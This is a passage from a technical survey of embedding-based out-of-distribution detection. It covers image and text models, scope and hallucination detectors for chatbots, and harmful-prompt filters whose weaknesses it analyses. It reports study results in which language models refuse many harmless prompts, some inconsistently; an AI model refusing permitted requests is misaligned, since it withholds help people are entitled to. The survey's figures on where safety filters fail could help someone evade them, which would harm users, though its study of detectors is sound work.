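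Collapse is not a reliable sign of good detection in their results either. Their version of a small vision transformer was slightly less collapsed by the main measure than the ordinary one, yet it accepted 83.2% of OOD inputs, compared with 90.2% for the ordinary one. Compact known classes help detection if unknown inputs fall between them, but not if the same training pulls unknown inputs into the clusters.

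### Features from a general encoder

A frozen DINOv2 encoder, not trained on the eight datasets, shows the opposite pattern from the fine-tuned classifiers. Using Mahalanobis distance on its features, Yang and colleagues obtained an average FPR95 of 1.1% across domains and 81.2% within them. The encoder separates tissue slides from chest X-rays almost perfectly but is poor at separating one type of tissue from another.

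Their colon results suggest that the features contained information about the withheld tissue types, although they attribute the failure within a domain to a lack of class information in the features. FPR95 was 100%, but the AUROC was 0.29, which means that withheld types usually scored as more normal than known ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.71, but a developer without OOD examples would have had no reason to reverse it.

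*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a more direct comparison because it applies the kNN score to DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. Over ten datasets, the frozen encoder had an average FPR95 of 0.9% for inputs from other domains and 79.7% for confusable inputs from the same domain. Fine-tuning with labels on the known classes improved detection of confusable inputs, lowering their FPR95 to 61.9%, but made inputs from other domains much harder to detect, raising theirs to 25.4%.

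The paper explains the loss with the same kind of information argument as for training without labels. If every training image comes from one domain and the embedding keeps only what distinguishes the classes, the embedding has zero mutual information with the domain features. The experiments do not measure this mutual information, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may fail to use information that is present.

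Another detector uses two encoders. Frozen DINOv2 features first screen out inputs that lie farther from the bank than 99% of training images, and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 then scores the rest. With the kNN score in the second stage, FPR95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5% across domains but barely changed within a domain, going from 64.4% to 64.3%. A withheld class from the familiar domain lies close enough to the bank to pass the first stage, so the second stage still has to separate it from the known classes.

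### Teacher-Guided Training

*Beyond the Class Subspace* instead proposes a way to put the lost information back into a single encoder. In Teacher-Guided Training, a frozen DINOv2 network, the teacher, supplies an additional target while the classifier, the student, learns:

1. Compute the teacher's features u for every training image, their overall average μ and the average of each class.
2. Subtract μ from u, then remove the directions that separate the class averages. The residual describes variation such as style, texture and imaging method.
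3. Add a small network h that tries to predict this residual, u_dom, from the student's embedding z.
4. Train the student on both tasks at once, then discard the teacher and h.

The combined loss is

L = L_class + λ(1 − cos(h(z), u_dom)),

averaged over the training images, with λ = 1 in the main tests. The first term rewards correct classification. The second is smallest when the predicted residual points in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student has to keep information that classification alone would let it drop. The final detector takes no longer to run than before.

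With a ResNet-50 as the student, the kNN score's average FPR95 across domains fell from 35.0% to 22.7%, and it improved on all eight datasets. Within a domain, the average fell only from 70.3% to 68.4%, and the score improved on four datasets and got worse on four. The average fell only because of clothing, where FPR95 dropped from 79.1% to 61.2%. The average over the other seven datasets rose by 0.4 points.

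A higher effective rank did not guarantee a large gain, even across domains. On yoga poses, the rank rose tenfold, from 4.5 to 47.0, but FPR95 fell only from 33.9% to 28.3%. On satellite images, the rank doubled and FPR95 fell from 31.4% to 4.7%. The gain depends on whether the added directions separate the inputs in question, not on how many directions are added. The teacher's residual mostly describes variation within the known classes, and a withheld class may share all of that variation.

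Mahalanobis distance improved more than the kNN score with the same retrained networks. Its FPR95 within a domain fell from 70.1% to 59.1%. The new training evidently added some information about withheld classes that the kNN score captured poorly.

### A better score or a different encoder?

A score can recover outweighed information by giving more weight to the directions that separate ID from OOD inputs, but those directions are hard to find. ID data can be used to estimate how much known inputs vary in each direction, but not to tell which direction an unknown class will differ in. Li and colleagues' results also show that directions that work well for one kind of OOD input can work badly for another.

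If the embedding lacks the information needed to separate two inputs, the detector needs a different encoder, or the same encoder trained further on a task that depends on that information. In the three-class example, a network that had also learned to tell dog breeds apart would have had to record details that separate dogs from cats. General pretraining makes an encoder more likely to record the relevant difference, but the frozen DINOv2 results show that a distance score may still not detect it.

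If a developer can collect even a modest number of inputs that the detector misses, training a linear classifier on the existing embeddings can help show whether the encoder or the kNN score is at fault. If the classifier separates new examples of these inputs from known ones well where the kNN score does not, the encoder is adequate and the score is the problem. If the classifier also fails despite having enough examples, the encoder is the more likely cause, although a nonlinear classifier might still find a difference.

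## Does the same happen with text, prompts and code?

The same happens with text. A frozen language model separates newsgroup posts from film reviews almost perfectly by distance, much as the frozen DINOv2 encoder separated tissue slides from chest X-rays, but it often misses a new topic within the same kind of text.

### Text from another source

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on varied text. Their ID inputs were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, and their OOD inputs came from seven other collections. They computed the kNN score on the pretrained model's embeddings, and again after fine-tuning the model for ten passes to sort the posts by topic. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts:

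| OOD dataset | AUROC, pretrained | FPR95, pretrained | AUROC, fine-tuned | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.973 | 15.5% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.954 | 26.3% |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.922 | 41.0% |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.949 | 26.4% |
| NewsCategory (news headlines) | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.939 | 33.9% |
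| CLINC150 (chatbot requests) | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.953 | 24.7% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.988 | 1.9% | 0.951 | 29.2% |

Longer fine-tuning made detection worse. In one version of the training, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

The angles between embeddings help explain the decline. In the pretrained model, the averages of the newsgroup topics are 1.5 degrees apart, and a post typically lies 4.3 degrees from its own topic's average. The posts therefore form one tight cluster, far from other kinds of text. After one pass of fine-tuning, the topic averages are 91 degrees apart, and a post typically lies about 20 degrees from its own topic's average. The known posts now cover much more of the space, and OOD texts fall into the gaps between topics, where they are closer to known posts.

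The pretrained model, however, was 5% accurate at classifying the 20 topics, no better than guessing. Training only a final layer on the frozen embeddings raised accuracy to 61%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. A developer could use a frozen copy for detection and a fine-tuned one for classification, but would have to run both.

Length and format probably contributed to the perfect scores. Newsgroup posts often run to several paragraphs, while most of the OOD texts are a sentence or two. The exception is IMDB, whose reviews are also long, and it is the only collection in which the pretrained model missed any texts.

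Another of their tests shows that the score responds to style. With IMDB reviews as ID inputs and SST-2 sentences as OOD inputs, the pretrained model's AUROC was 0.967, even though both datasets contain opinions about films labelled positive or negative. Under OpenOOD's definition, the short SST-2 sentences would be ID, and a sentiment classifier should accept them.

### New topics from the same source

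For a test of confusable inputs, Uppaal and colleagues split the NewsCategory headlines by topic and treated some topics as OOD. Here fine-tuning had the opposite effect:

| Detector | AUROC, pretrained | FPR95, pretrained | AUROC, fine-tuned | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN score | 0.816 | 84.5% | 0.925 | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 93.9% | 0.877 | 46.7% |

Of 100 headlines on unknown topics, the kNN score would catch about 15 with the pretrained model and 53 with the fine-tuned one. In the pretrained model, the averages of the known topics are 3 degrees apart, while a headline typically lies 9 degrees from its own topic's average. If an unknown topic is also only a few degrees away, the ordinary variation between headlines hides it. Fine-tuning moves the known averages 89 degrees apart, and the differences it brings out evidently also separate some unknown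 topics from the known ones.

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on image classes had the same two effects.

### Requests outside a chatbot's scope

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to test chatbots, with 150 supported intents and a set of unsupported requests. In the table above, Uppaal and colleagues' detector separated CLINC150 requests from newsgroup posts without error. The task is much harder when CLINC150's supported requests are the ID inputs.

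*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) compared two detectors on near and far tests, using two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. Neither is a nearest-neighbour detector, so the results show how difficult each task is but don't measure how well the kNN score would do.

The first detector is a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable a text is under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The detector learns which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer for in-scope text, then flags texts with unusual sequences. These are the AUROCs for the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters:

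| Test | Feature sequences, 2B | Feature sequences, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups against four other collections | 0.92–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| SNIPS, two withheld intents | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ROSTD, unsupported requests | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| AG News, unseen topics (average of four splits) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
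| CLINC150, unsupported requests | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Inputs from the same source can still be easy to tell apart. In SNIPS, the supported requests are about music, books and films, while the withheld ones are about the weather and restaurant bookings. The two groups share few words, and both detectors do well.

CLINC150 is harder, probably because its 150 intents are so varied. Shaheen and Mendelson argue that many intents activate the same broad features, which are too coarse to separate supported from unsupported requests. Likewise, the kNN score's losses are larger with 1,000 ImageNet classes than with 200. Most unsupported requests in CLINC150 don't closely resemble any one intent. Those that do would probably be even harder to detect, such as a request for a bill's due date sent to a chatbot that can only give its balance.

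Some of the misses on AG News are reasonable. When business news was in scope and science and technology news was not, one of the articles that looked most in-scope was headlined "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales". It is labelled science and technology, but most readers would call it business news. Accepting it is still scored as an error, as with mislabelled ImageNet pictures.

### Questions a knowledge base cannot answer

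Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. If the documents do not cover the question, the model may produce a fluent but unsupported answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that block questions the documents do not cover before the system answers them.

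Their kNN detector compared each question with known in-scope questions, using k = 3. When half of the test questions came from other subject areas, its accuracy was 93.5% to 97.6% across four collections. Accuracy was only 74.3% on out-of-scope questions that GPT-4o had written after seeing real questions and replies from a COVID-19 chatbot. It was 77.1% in a similar test on substance use and 70.6% on hostile messages that 4chan users had sent to the COVID-19 chatbot.

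However, accuracy depends on the mix of inputs, and these harder tests were not evenly balanced. On the 4chan messages, several quite different detectors had the same accuracy, 76.6%, and most messages fell outside the boundaries some of them had learned. The detectors with matching scores may have flagged every message, in which case 76.6% is the share of out-of-scope messages and the kNN detector did worse than a rule that rejects everything.

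A language model can also judge whether a question is in scope. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 150 supported COVID-19 questions and 150 messages from 4chan. It caught 89 of the 4chan messages and wrongly flagged 24 supported questions. A small statistical model fitted to the embeddings caught 48 and wrongly flagged 16. GPT-4o took about 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 26 microseconds for the small model and 27 for the kNN score once the embedding was ready.

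The 4chan set also contains some answerable questions. For the messages that GPT-4o missed, human raters scored the chatbot's replies 4.6 out of 5 for relevance on average, so some of those misses may have been correct decisions.

### Answers that resemble their sources

Even when the documents cover the question, the language model may state something they do not support, which is called a hallucination. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether embeddings can detect this. The basic score is

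1 − the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any retrieved document.

It is in effect a kNN score with k = 1, where the bank contains only the documents retrieved for that question. The main results use the average of this score, a trained model's estimate of whether the documents imply the answer, and a measure of how well the individual words match.

To set the threshold, Sinha sorted the scores of known hallucinations and chose the value that 95% of them exceeded. The results on new answers were:

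| Dataset | Source of the wrong answers | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The swapped answers are far outliers in this test. Sinha took them from questions on the same general topic, but their average score was 0.493, compared with 0.110 for faithful answers. The two groups' scores did not overlap. On HaluEval the averages were 0.332 and 0.302, a difference much smaller than the variation within each group.

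On HaluEval, embedding distance alone also flagged every faithful answer, so the other two measures did not cause the failure. A larger encoder from OpenAI gave the same result.

When Sinha lowered the target so that the detector caught only 81% of HaluEval's hallucinations, it still flagged 90% of faithful answers. Flagging answers at random would have caught as many hallucinations while flagging only about 81% of faithful answers. This can happen even though hallucinations have the higher average score, because their scores vary more. Some hallucinated answers are closer to the source than almost any faithful answer, perhaps because they repeat its wording with one fact changed. Catching 95% of hallucinations required lowering the threshold to 0.060, which is two standard deviations below the average score for faithful answers.

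GPT-4o-mini, which judged answers by reading them with their documents, flagged 7% of faithful answers but caught only 67% of hallucinations. Sinha estimated that the embedding-based score would flag about 78% of faithful answers if it also caught 67% of hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini's 7% comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 14%, but the gap is far larger than that uncertainty.

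Hallucinations score higher on average than faithful texts in both datasets, at 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. The gap is larger on WikiBio, but the direction is the same, so the averages do not support Sinha's description of the WikiBio scores as reversed. The 50% false-alarm rate on WikiBio is also imprecise, because it is based on only about 19 faithful biographies out of 238.

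A check of 30 examples from each dataset suggests why the gaps differ. On WikiBio, 73% of the hallucinations invented biographical facts absent from the source. On HaluEval, 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduced an error. Sinha concludes that hallucinations become harder to detect with embeddings as language models improve. The evidence is weak, because the two datasets also differ in their tasks. On RAGTruth, the false-alarm rate was 86% to 89% for models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama 2 family and Mistral. Error type is therefore a better-supported explanation than model quality.

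### The same search on different vectors

Whether an answer is faithful depends on how it relates to a document, but a sentence embedding mostly represents what a text is about. Nearest-neighbour search may work better on vectors from a model that has already compared the answer with the document.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested this. kNNGuard is a filter that compares each new input with a bank of 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. The 13 nearest examples vote on whether to allow the input, with closer ones counting for more. Unlike the kNN score, kNNGuard needs examples of what to reject.

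kNNGuard can search two kinds of vectors. One is an ordinary sentence embedding. The other is a language model's hidden state, meaning its internal activations, taken at the last token after the model has read an instruction to classify the input. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Ronchetti measured these AUROCs with the original bank of short examples, averaged over tests with the language models Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B:

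| Task | Length in tokens | Sentence embeddings | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 257–1,000 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Harmful content | Over 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Hallucinations | Up to 256 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Hallucinations | 257–1,000 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Hallucinations | Over 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Sentence embeddings separate harmful from harmless content fairly well but are near chance at detecting hallucinations, whatever the input length. A right answer and a wrong one about the same passage have nearly the same subject and wording, so the nearest examples do little to distinguish them. Adding labelled hallucinations to the bank did not help. Truncation cannot be the main cause. The original encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, so it missed the answer in the longest inputs, but the short inputs fit in full, and an encoder that could read the long ones did no better.

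Nearest-neighbour search on hidden states detected short hallucinations almost perfectly. The language model had already compared the answer with the passage, and its last hidden state contained the result of that comparison. The problem with sentence embeddings therefore came from the encoder rather than the search.

The 0.99 figure may still be too high. All the short examples in the hallucination bank came from HaluEval, so the detector may have picked up patterns specific to that dataset. The length groups probably also come from different source datasets, so length may not explain the whole decline.

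However, length does shift the hidden states. On the hallucination data with Qwen, the average hidden state of allowed examples in the bank had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the average for short new allowed inputs, but only 0.26 to the average for long ones. A long, ordinary input therefore looks like a far outlier when the bank contains short examples.

Adding longer examples to the bank raised the AUROC for medium-length hallucinations from 0.71 to 0.85. For the longest hallucinations, the best result was only 0.61. Detection of harmful content improved more, from 0.55 to 0.83 on the longest inputs, when Ronchetti used a separate bank for long texts and scored the hidden state at every 256th token. Harmful content often runs through a whole text, whereas a hallucination may depend on one sentence in the passage and one word in the answer.

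### Harmful prompts

A filter for harmful prompts could use a bank of safe ones and flag whatever lies far from them. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, took this approach, with about 40,000 prompts from collections of instructions and conversations as the safe data. They compared their own method, T3, with several existing detectors, including the plain kNN score. These are the results for kNN and the better-performing of two T3 versions on toxic comments:

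| Test set | kNN AUROC | kNN FPR95 | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxic or hateful text* | | | | |
| CivilComments | 0.80 | 87.9% | 0.97 | 17.2% |
| Davidson | 0.77 | 94.3% | 0.99 | 3.5% |
| HASOC | 0.83 | 82.4% | 0.96 | 18.6% |
| HatEval | 0.84 | 80.6% | 0.99 | 4.1% |
| OffensEval | 0.80 | 90.0% | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.80 | 83.0% | 0.97 | 16.7% |
| *Harmful requests* | | | | |
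| AdvBench | 0.42 | 100% | 0.96 | 17.3% |
| BeaverTails | 0.22 | 99.7% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.56 | 95.5% | 0.81 | 58.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.67 | 95.6% | 0.86 | 45.4% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.38 | 100% | 0.76 | 68.0% |
| XSTest | 0.45 | 100% | 0.58 | 87.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers fit the opposite convention. In a test with 600 toxic and 1,500 safe prompts, they report 22.17%. 133 out of 600 rounds to that value, but no whole number out of 1,500 does. So the figures are most likely the share of harmful texts that pass when the detector accepts 95% of safe prompts. On that reading, the plain kNN score let through at least 80% of the harmful texts in every test set.

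The kNN score did better on toxic comments than on harmful requests, probably because of the texts' format. The safe bank consists largely of questions and instructions, while most of the toxic texts are social-media posts. The tests include no harmless posts, so a detector could do well by reacting to the format alone. A harmful request is an instruction, often short and clear, and may resemble the bank more than an unusual safe prompt does. The AUROC of 0.22 on BeaverTails means that when a harmful prompt was paired with a safe one, the harmful prompt scored as more normal in 78% of pairs.

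### What T3 adds to the distance

T3 uses several measures of how a prompt fits among its neighbours:

1. Embed the prompt with three different encoders and scale each vector to length one.
2. For each encoder, draw a ball around every bank vector that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the bank. Record whether the prompt falls inside any ball (precision) and how many balls contain it (density).
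3. Draw a ball around the prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. Record whether the ball contains any bank vector (coverage) and what share of the bank it contains (recall).
4. Fit a statistical model to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts, and flag prompts whose numbers are unusual.

The balls in the second step are small where the bank is dense and large where it is sparse. A prompt just outside a tight group can therefore stand out even if its distance is small, as with the local outlier factor.

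However, most of T3's gain comes from the third step. In an experiment on four test sets, precision and density alone gave an FPR95 of 21% to 35%. Recall and coverage alone gave 0.1% to 3.9%, and all four measures together gave 0.1% to 1.6%. FPR95 on RealToxicityPrompts was 1.6% in this experiment but 16.7% in the main tests, so the settings evidently differed.

A prompt's recall and coverage depend on which other prompts arrive with it. Suppose a harmful prompt lies 0.8 from the nearest bank vector. If the test contains hundreds of similar harmful prompts, its k-th nearest neighbour among them may be only 0.5 away. A ball of that radius around the prompt contains no bank vector, so coverage is zero and the prompt looks suspicious. If it arrives among ordinary prompts instead, its k-th nearest neighbour may be 0.9 away. The ball then includes the bank vector and the prompt looks more normal,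 although neither the prompt nor the bank has changed. A deployed filter would usually receive harmful prompts mixed with ordinary ones, so T3 may perform worse in use than on benchmarks.

A fairer test of confusable prompts uses OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and safe prompts that look risky. With the safe prompts as ID inputs, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 5, listed as CIDER, had an AUROC of 0.79 and an FPR95 of 71%. T3 had an AUROC of 0.93 and an FPR95 of 25%. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, had a lower AUROC than T3, at 0.89, but missed only 15% of the toxic prompts.

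Prompts that look harmless to a person can still be far from safe ones in embedding space. On 46 harmful requests worded to look innocent, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed two. But all the safe prompts in that test came from one collection, so differences between the sources may have made the task easier.

T3 failed on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired replies in which people had chosen one and rejected the other. With the rejected replies as OOD inputs, every method Ganguly and colleagues tested had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the chosen replies, many of which also contain toxic language. The chosen and rejected replies were also very close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The labels are doubtful too, since a rejected reply may just be the less helpful of two harmless ones.

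### Similar prompts, different decisions

Two prompts may also be close because they mean the same thing, yet the language model answers one and refuses the other. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with about 10,000 prompts, made by rewording 2,000 originals in ways meant to keep their intent. The prompts were meant to be harmless, so the study counted every refusal as a mistake. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

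The researchers used sentence embeddings to find the five accepted prompts nearest to each refused prompt. They measured how differently the language model processed the two prompts in each pair, using its token embeddings, predicted probabilities and uncertainty. Even among pairs with a similarity of 0.9 to 1.0, these differences ranged from small to large, so sentence similarity was a poor guide to how the model would treat two prompts.

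Models with the same refusal rate could also differ in consistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By Anonto and colleagues' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly conflicted with how it treated similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

Here the embedding may correctly place the prompts together, and the refusal may be the error. A filter like kNNGuard needs a bank of labelled examples. If developers label prompts by whether a model refused them, near-identical prompts can get opposite labels, which makes a vote among neighbours unreliable.

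Some of the apparent inconsistency may be legitimate. Anonto and colleagues accepted rewordings with a similarity as low as 0.60, so the meaning of some may have changed. They also kept prompts with mid-range automatic risk scores, some of which may have been borderline. The closest low-risk rewordings are better evidence, and Mistral 7B still refused 4.2% of those.

### A vulnerable function and its patch

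Code contains even closer confusable pairs, such as a vulnerable function and its corrected version, which have the same subject, purpose and style. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.99 for T3 on harmful prompts about code, but their safe bank held general-purpose prompts, so T3 could have flagged the harmful prompts because they were about code. The result therefore doesn't show whether T3 can tell a vulnerable function from its corrected version.

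Suppose a function returns entry i from a list of n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1. The vulnerable version checks that `i <= n` before reading the list, so when i equals n, it reads memory just past the end. The patched version checks that `i < n`. The two versions differ by one character, and everything an encoder might learn about the function's purpose is the same in both.

The kNN score cannot separate the two versions by more than the distance between their embeddings. Moving from the patched embedding p to the vulnerable embedding v changes the distance to each bank vector by at most ‖v − p‖, so the k-th smallest distance S obeys the same limit:

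|S(v) − S(p)| ≤ ‖v − p‖.

If the cosine similarity of the two versions is 0.999, their distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.999), or 0.045. Suppose that the scores of different patched functions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Even if every vulnerable version scored a full 0.045 higher than its patch, the AUROC would be only

Φ(0.045 / (0.15 × √2)) = Φ(0.21) = 0.58.

Adding the patched version to the bank makes the detector worse at catching the vulnerable one. With k = 1, the vulnerable function would score at most 0.045, probably lower than almost any new safe function. A bank with labelled examples of both safe and vulnerable functions has a similar weakness, since a function's nearest neighbours are likely to be functions that do the same job, whether or not they contain the error.

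In some cases the function's text does not determine the right label. The check `i <= n` is harmless if the rest of the program ensures that i is less than n, so the same function can be safe in one program and vulnerable in another. Its embedding is identical in both, so a detector given only the function cannot label both cases correctly. It would also need the code that calls the function.

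## Do parametric detectors do better on the same embeddings?

If two embeddings differ, another score may respond to the difference even when it hardly changes the kNN distance. A parametric detector fits a model of fixed form to the ID embeddings, usually one or more Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions), and flags inputs that are improbable under the model. After fitting the model, developers can discard the reference bank.

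### Mahalanobis distance

The most common parametric detector gives each class its own Gaussian but assumes that all of them have the same shape. Developers calculate the average embedding μ_c of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings vary around their class averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

M(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

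If known inputs vary independently along each direction, the formula divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction and adds up the results. A small deviation in a direction where known inputs hardly vary therefore adds a lot to the total.

Suppose an embedding has 512 independent directions. ID embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in 511 of them and 0.1 in the last, and an unknown class differs only by a shift of 0.3 in that last direction. The squared plain distance from the class average has a standard deviation of about 32 among ID inputs, and the shift adds only 0.09, so the AUROC is 0.50. Mahalanobis distance stretches the last direction tenfold, so the shift becomes 3 and adds 9 to the squared distance. This gives an AUROC of 0.58, as calculated earlier for 512 equal directions. A test along the last direction alone would reach 0.98.

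The result changes if known inputs vary a lot in the informative direction:

| Spread in the informative direction | Shift | AUROC, plain distance | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Mahalanobis distance gives the same result in all three cases because the shift is always three standard deviations. It does better than plain distance if the unknown class differs in directions where known inputs vary little, and worse if it differs in directions where they vary a lot.

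For ImageNet-1K with 2,048 features, a Gaussian model's class averages and shared covariance matrix take up about 25 megabytes, compared with 10.5 gigabytes for the full bank. The Gaussian model isn't necessarily faster, though. On the same ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured 35.8 milliseconds per image for Mahalanobis distance and 10.3 for the kNN score.

### Other parametric detectors

Like the local outlier factor, a parametric detector can allow for tight and loose classes. It does so by giving each class its own covariance matrix Σ_c:

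min_c [(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + ln det Σ_c].

The second term accounts for a wide Gaussian having a lower density at its centre than a narrow one. The drawback is that, with 2,048 features, each matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. The matrix cannot be inverted without a correction, because 1,300 images vary around their average in at most 1,299 directions.

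A Gaussian mixture allows several clusters within a class, for example one for dogs indoors and another for dogs on grass. Its density is a weighted sum of Gaussians,

p(z) = Σ_j π_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j),

and the score is −ln p(z). Here π_j is the share of embeddings in cluster j. Developers often ignore correlations between features to reduce the number of parameters. With one narrow Gaussian per bank vector, the mixture becomes a kernel density estimate, so mixtures lie between a single Gaussian and the neighbourhood methods.

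Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to remove variation that has nothing to do with class. It subtracts the distance to the average μ₀ of all ID embeddings, measured with their overall covariance Σ₀:

R(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

In a direction where all classes have the same average, the two terms are equal and cancel. With C classes, at most C − 1 directions remain, so ten classes leave at most nine of 512. If the unknown class's shift of three standard deviations lies in one of those nine, and the known classes are far apart in all nine, the AUROC rises from 0.58 to about 0.86. If the shift lies in one of the other 503, it cancels and the AUROC falls to 0.50.

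With 1,000 ImageNet classes, up to 999 directions can remain, more than the 768 features of a ViT-B/16. There may then be no direction to cancel completely, which could help explain why Li and colleagues saw little or no benefit on ImageNet-OOD with vision transformers.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the embedding with the classifier's class scores, or logits. It removes the principal directions of the ID embeddings and measures the length r(z) of what is left. A constant α, set on training data, puts this length on the same scale as the logits l_c. The score is

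V(z) = α r(z) − ln Σ_c exp(l_c(z)).

The second part is the energy score. The formula is equivalent to adding an "unknown" class with logit α r(z) and computing its probability. In an invented example, ln Σ_c exp(l_c) is 10 for two inputs, while α r(z) is 6 for the first and 12 for the second. The unknown class gets a probability of 2% for the first and 88% for the second.

ViM relies on ID embeddings lying close to a flat subspace and OOD embeddings lying farther from it. It weights all residual directions equally, so its performance depends on how many directions are removed.

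A parametric detector should beat the kNN score when its assumed shape is roughly right and the bank is small, because it uses all the data to estimate every parameter instead of relying on a few neighbours. The kNN score should do better when classes are curved, split into clusters or have many extreme values. The two approaches can be combined by multiplying every embedding by Σ^(−1/2) before the search, which turns the kNN score into a Mahalanobis distance between individual inputs. A comparison of the usual versions therefore changes both how much each direction counts and whether the detector measures distance to an average or to neighbours.

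### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of the score, researchers have to keep the encoder, layer, scaling, reference data and test sets the same. They also have to tune every score on the same data, and either all of the scores or none of them should use labelled OOD inputs.

Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, used different encoders for different methods. Their nearest-neighbour score ran on DINOv2, while Mahalanobis distance ran on two classifiers, with a single Gaussian for all ImageNet classes. These were the AUROCs:

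| Encoder | Score | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Mahalanobis distance | 0.568 | 0.895 |
| DeiT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.585 | 0.724 |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 0.587 | 0.851 |

On ObjectNet, the nearest-neighbour score does worse than Mahalanobis distance on one encoder and better on the other. The two Mahalanobis results differ by 0.17, more than either differs from the nearest-neighbour result, so the table is weak evidence about which score is better. Kazanskii and Kasianov state that the comparison does not control for the representation.

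The test sets complicate the comparison further. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs of ImageNet classes, and the ObjectNet images also came from ImageNet classes. Under OpenOOD's definition, a good detector should accept both.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) appears to favour Mahalanobis distance but has a similar problem. Ray combined features from an early and a late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and calculated their Mahalanobis distance after scaling. A small network then turned this distance and two other measures into a final score. Ray trained that network on known images along with 5,000 images of house numbers and 2,000 of noise, all labelled as known or OOD. The final score had an average AUROC of 0.948 over three OOD datasets, compared with 0.897 for the kNN score.

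But the kNN score ran on another network, which classified 87.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly instead of 93.1%. It also used only one layer and no labelled OOD images. The two plain scores did share a network, and there kNN won easily:

| OOD dataset | kNN | Plain Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.607 |
| 50 classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.849 | 0.575 |
| Noise | 0.991 | 0.856 |
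| Average | 0.897 | 0.679 |

Even this comparison may be unfair, because the kNN score used cosine distance, which ignores embedding length, while the plain Mahalanobis score apparently used unscaled embeddings.

The labelled house numbers don't seem to explain the full method's high result. In its default version, the average was 0.937 with them and 0.938 when noise was the only OOD training data. Using only the late layer lowered the average to 0.927. Ray also found that training the encoder to pull examples of the same class closer together reduced the average from 0.948 to 0.937, a difference only slightly larger than the 0.0085 standard deviation between repeated runs.

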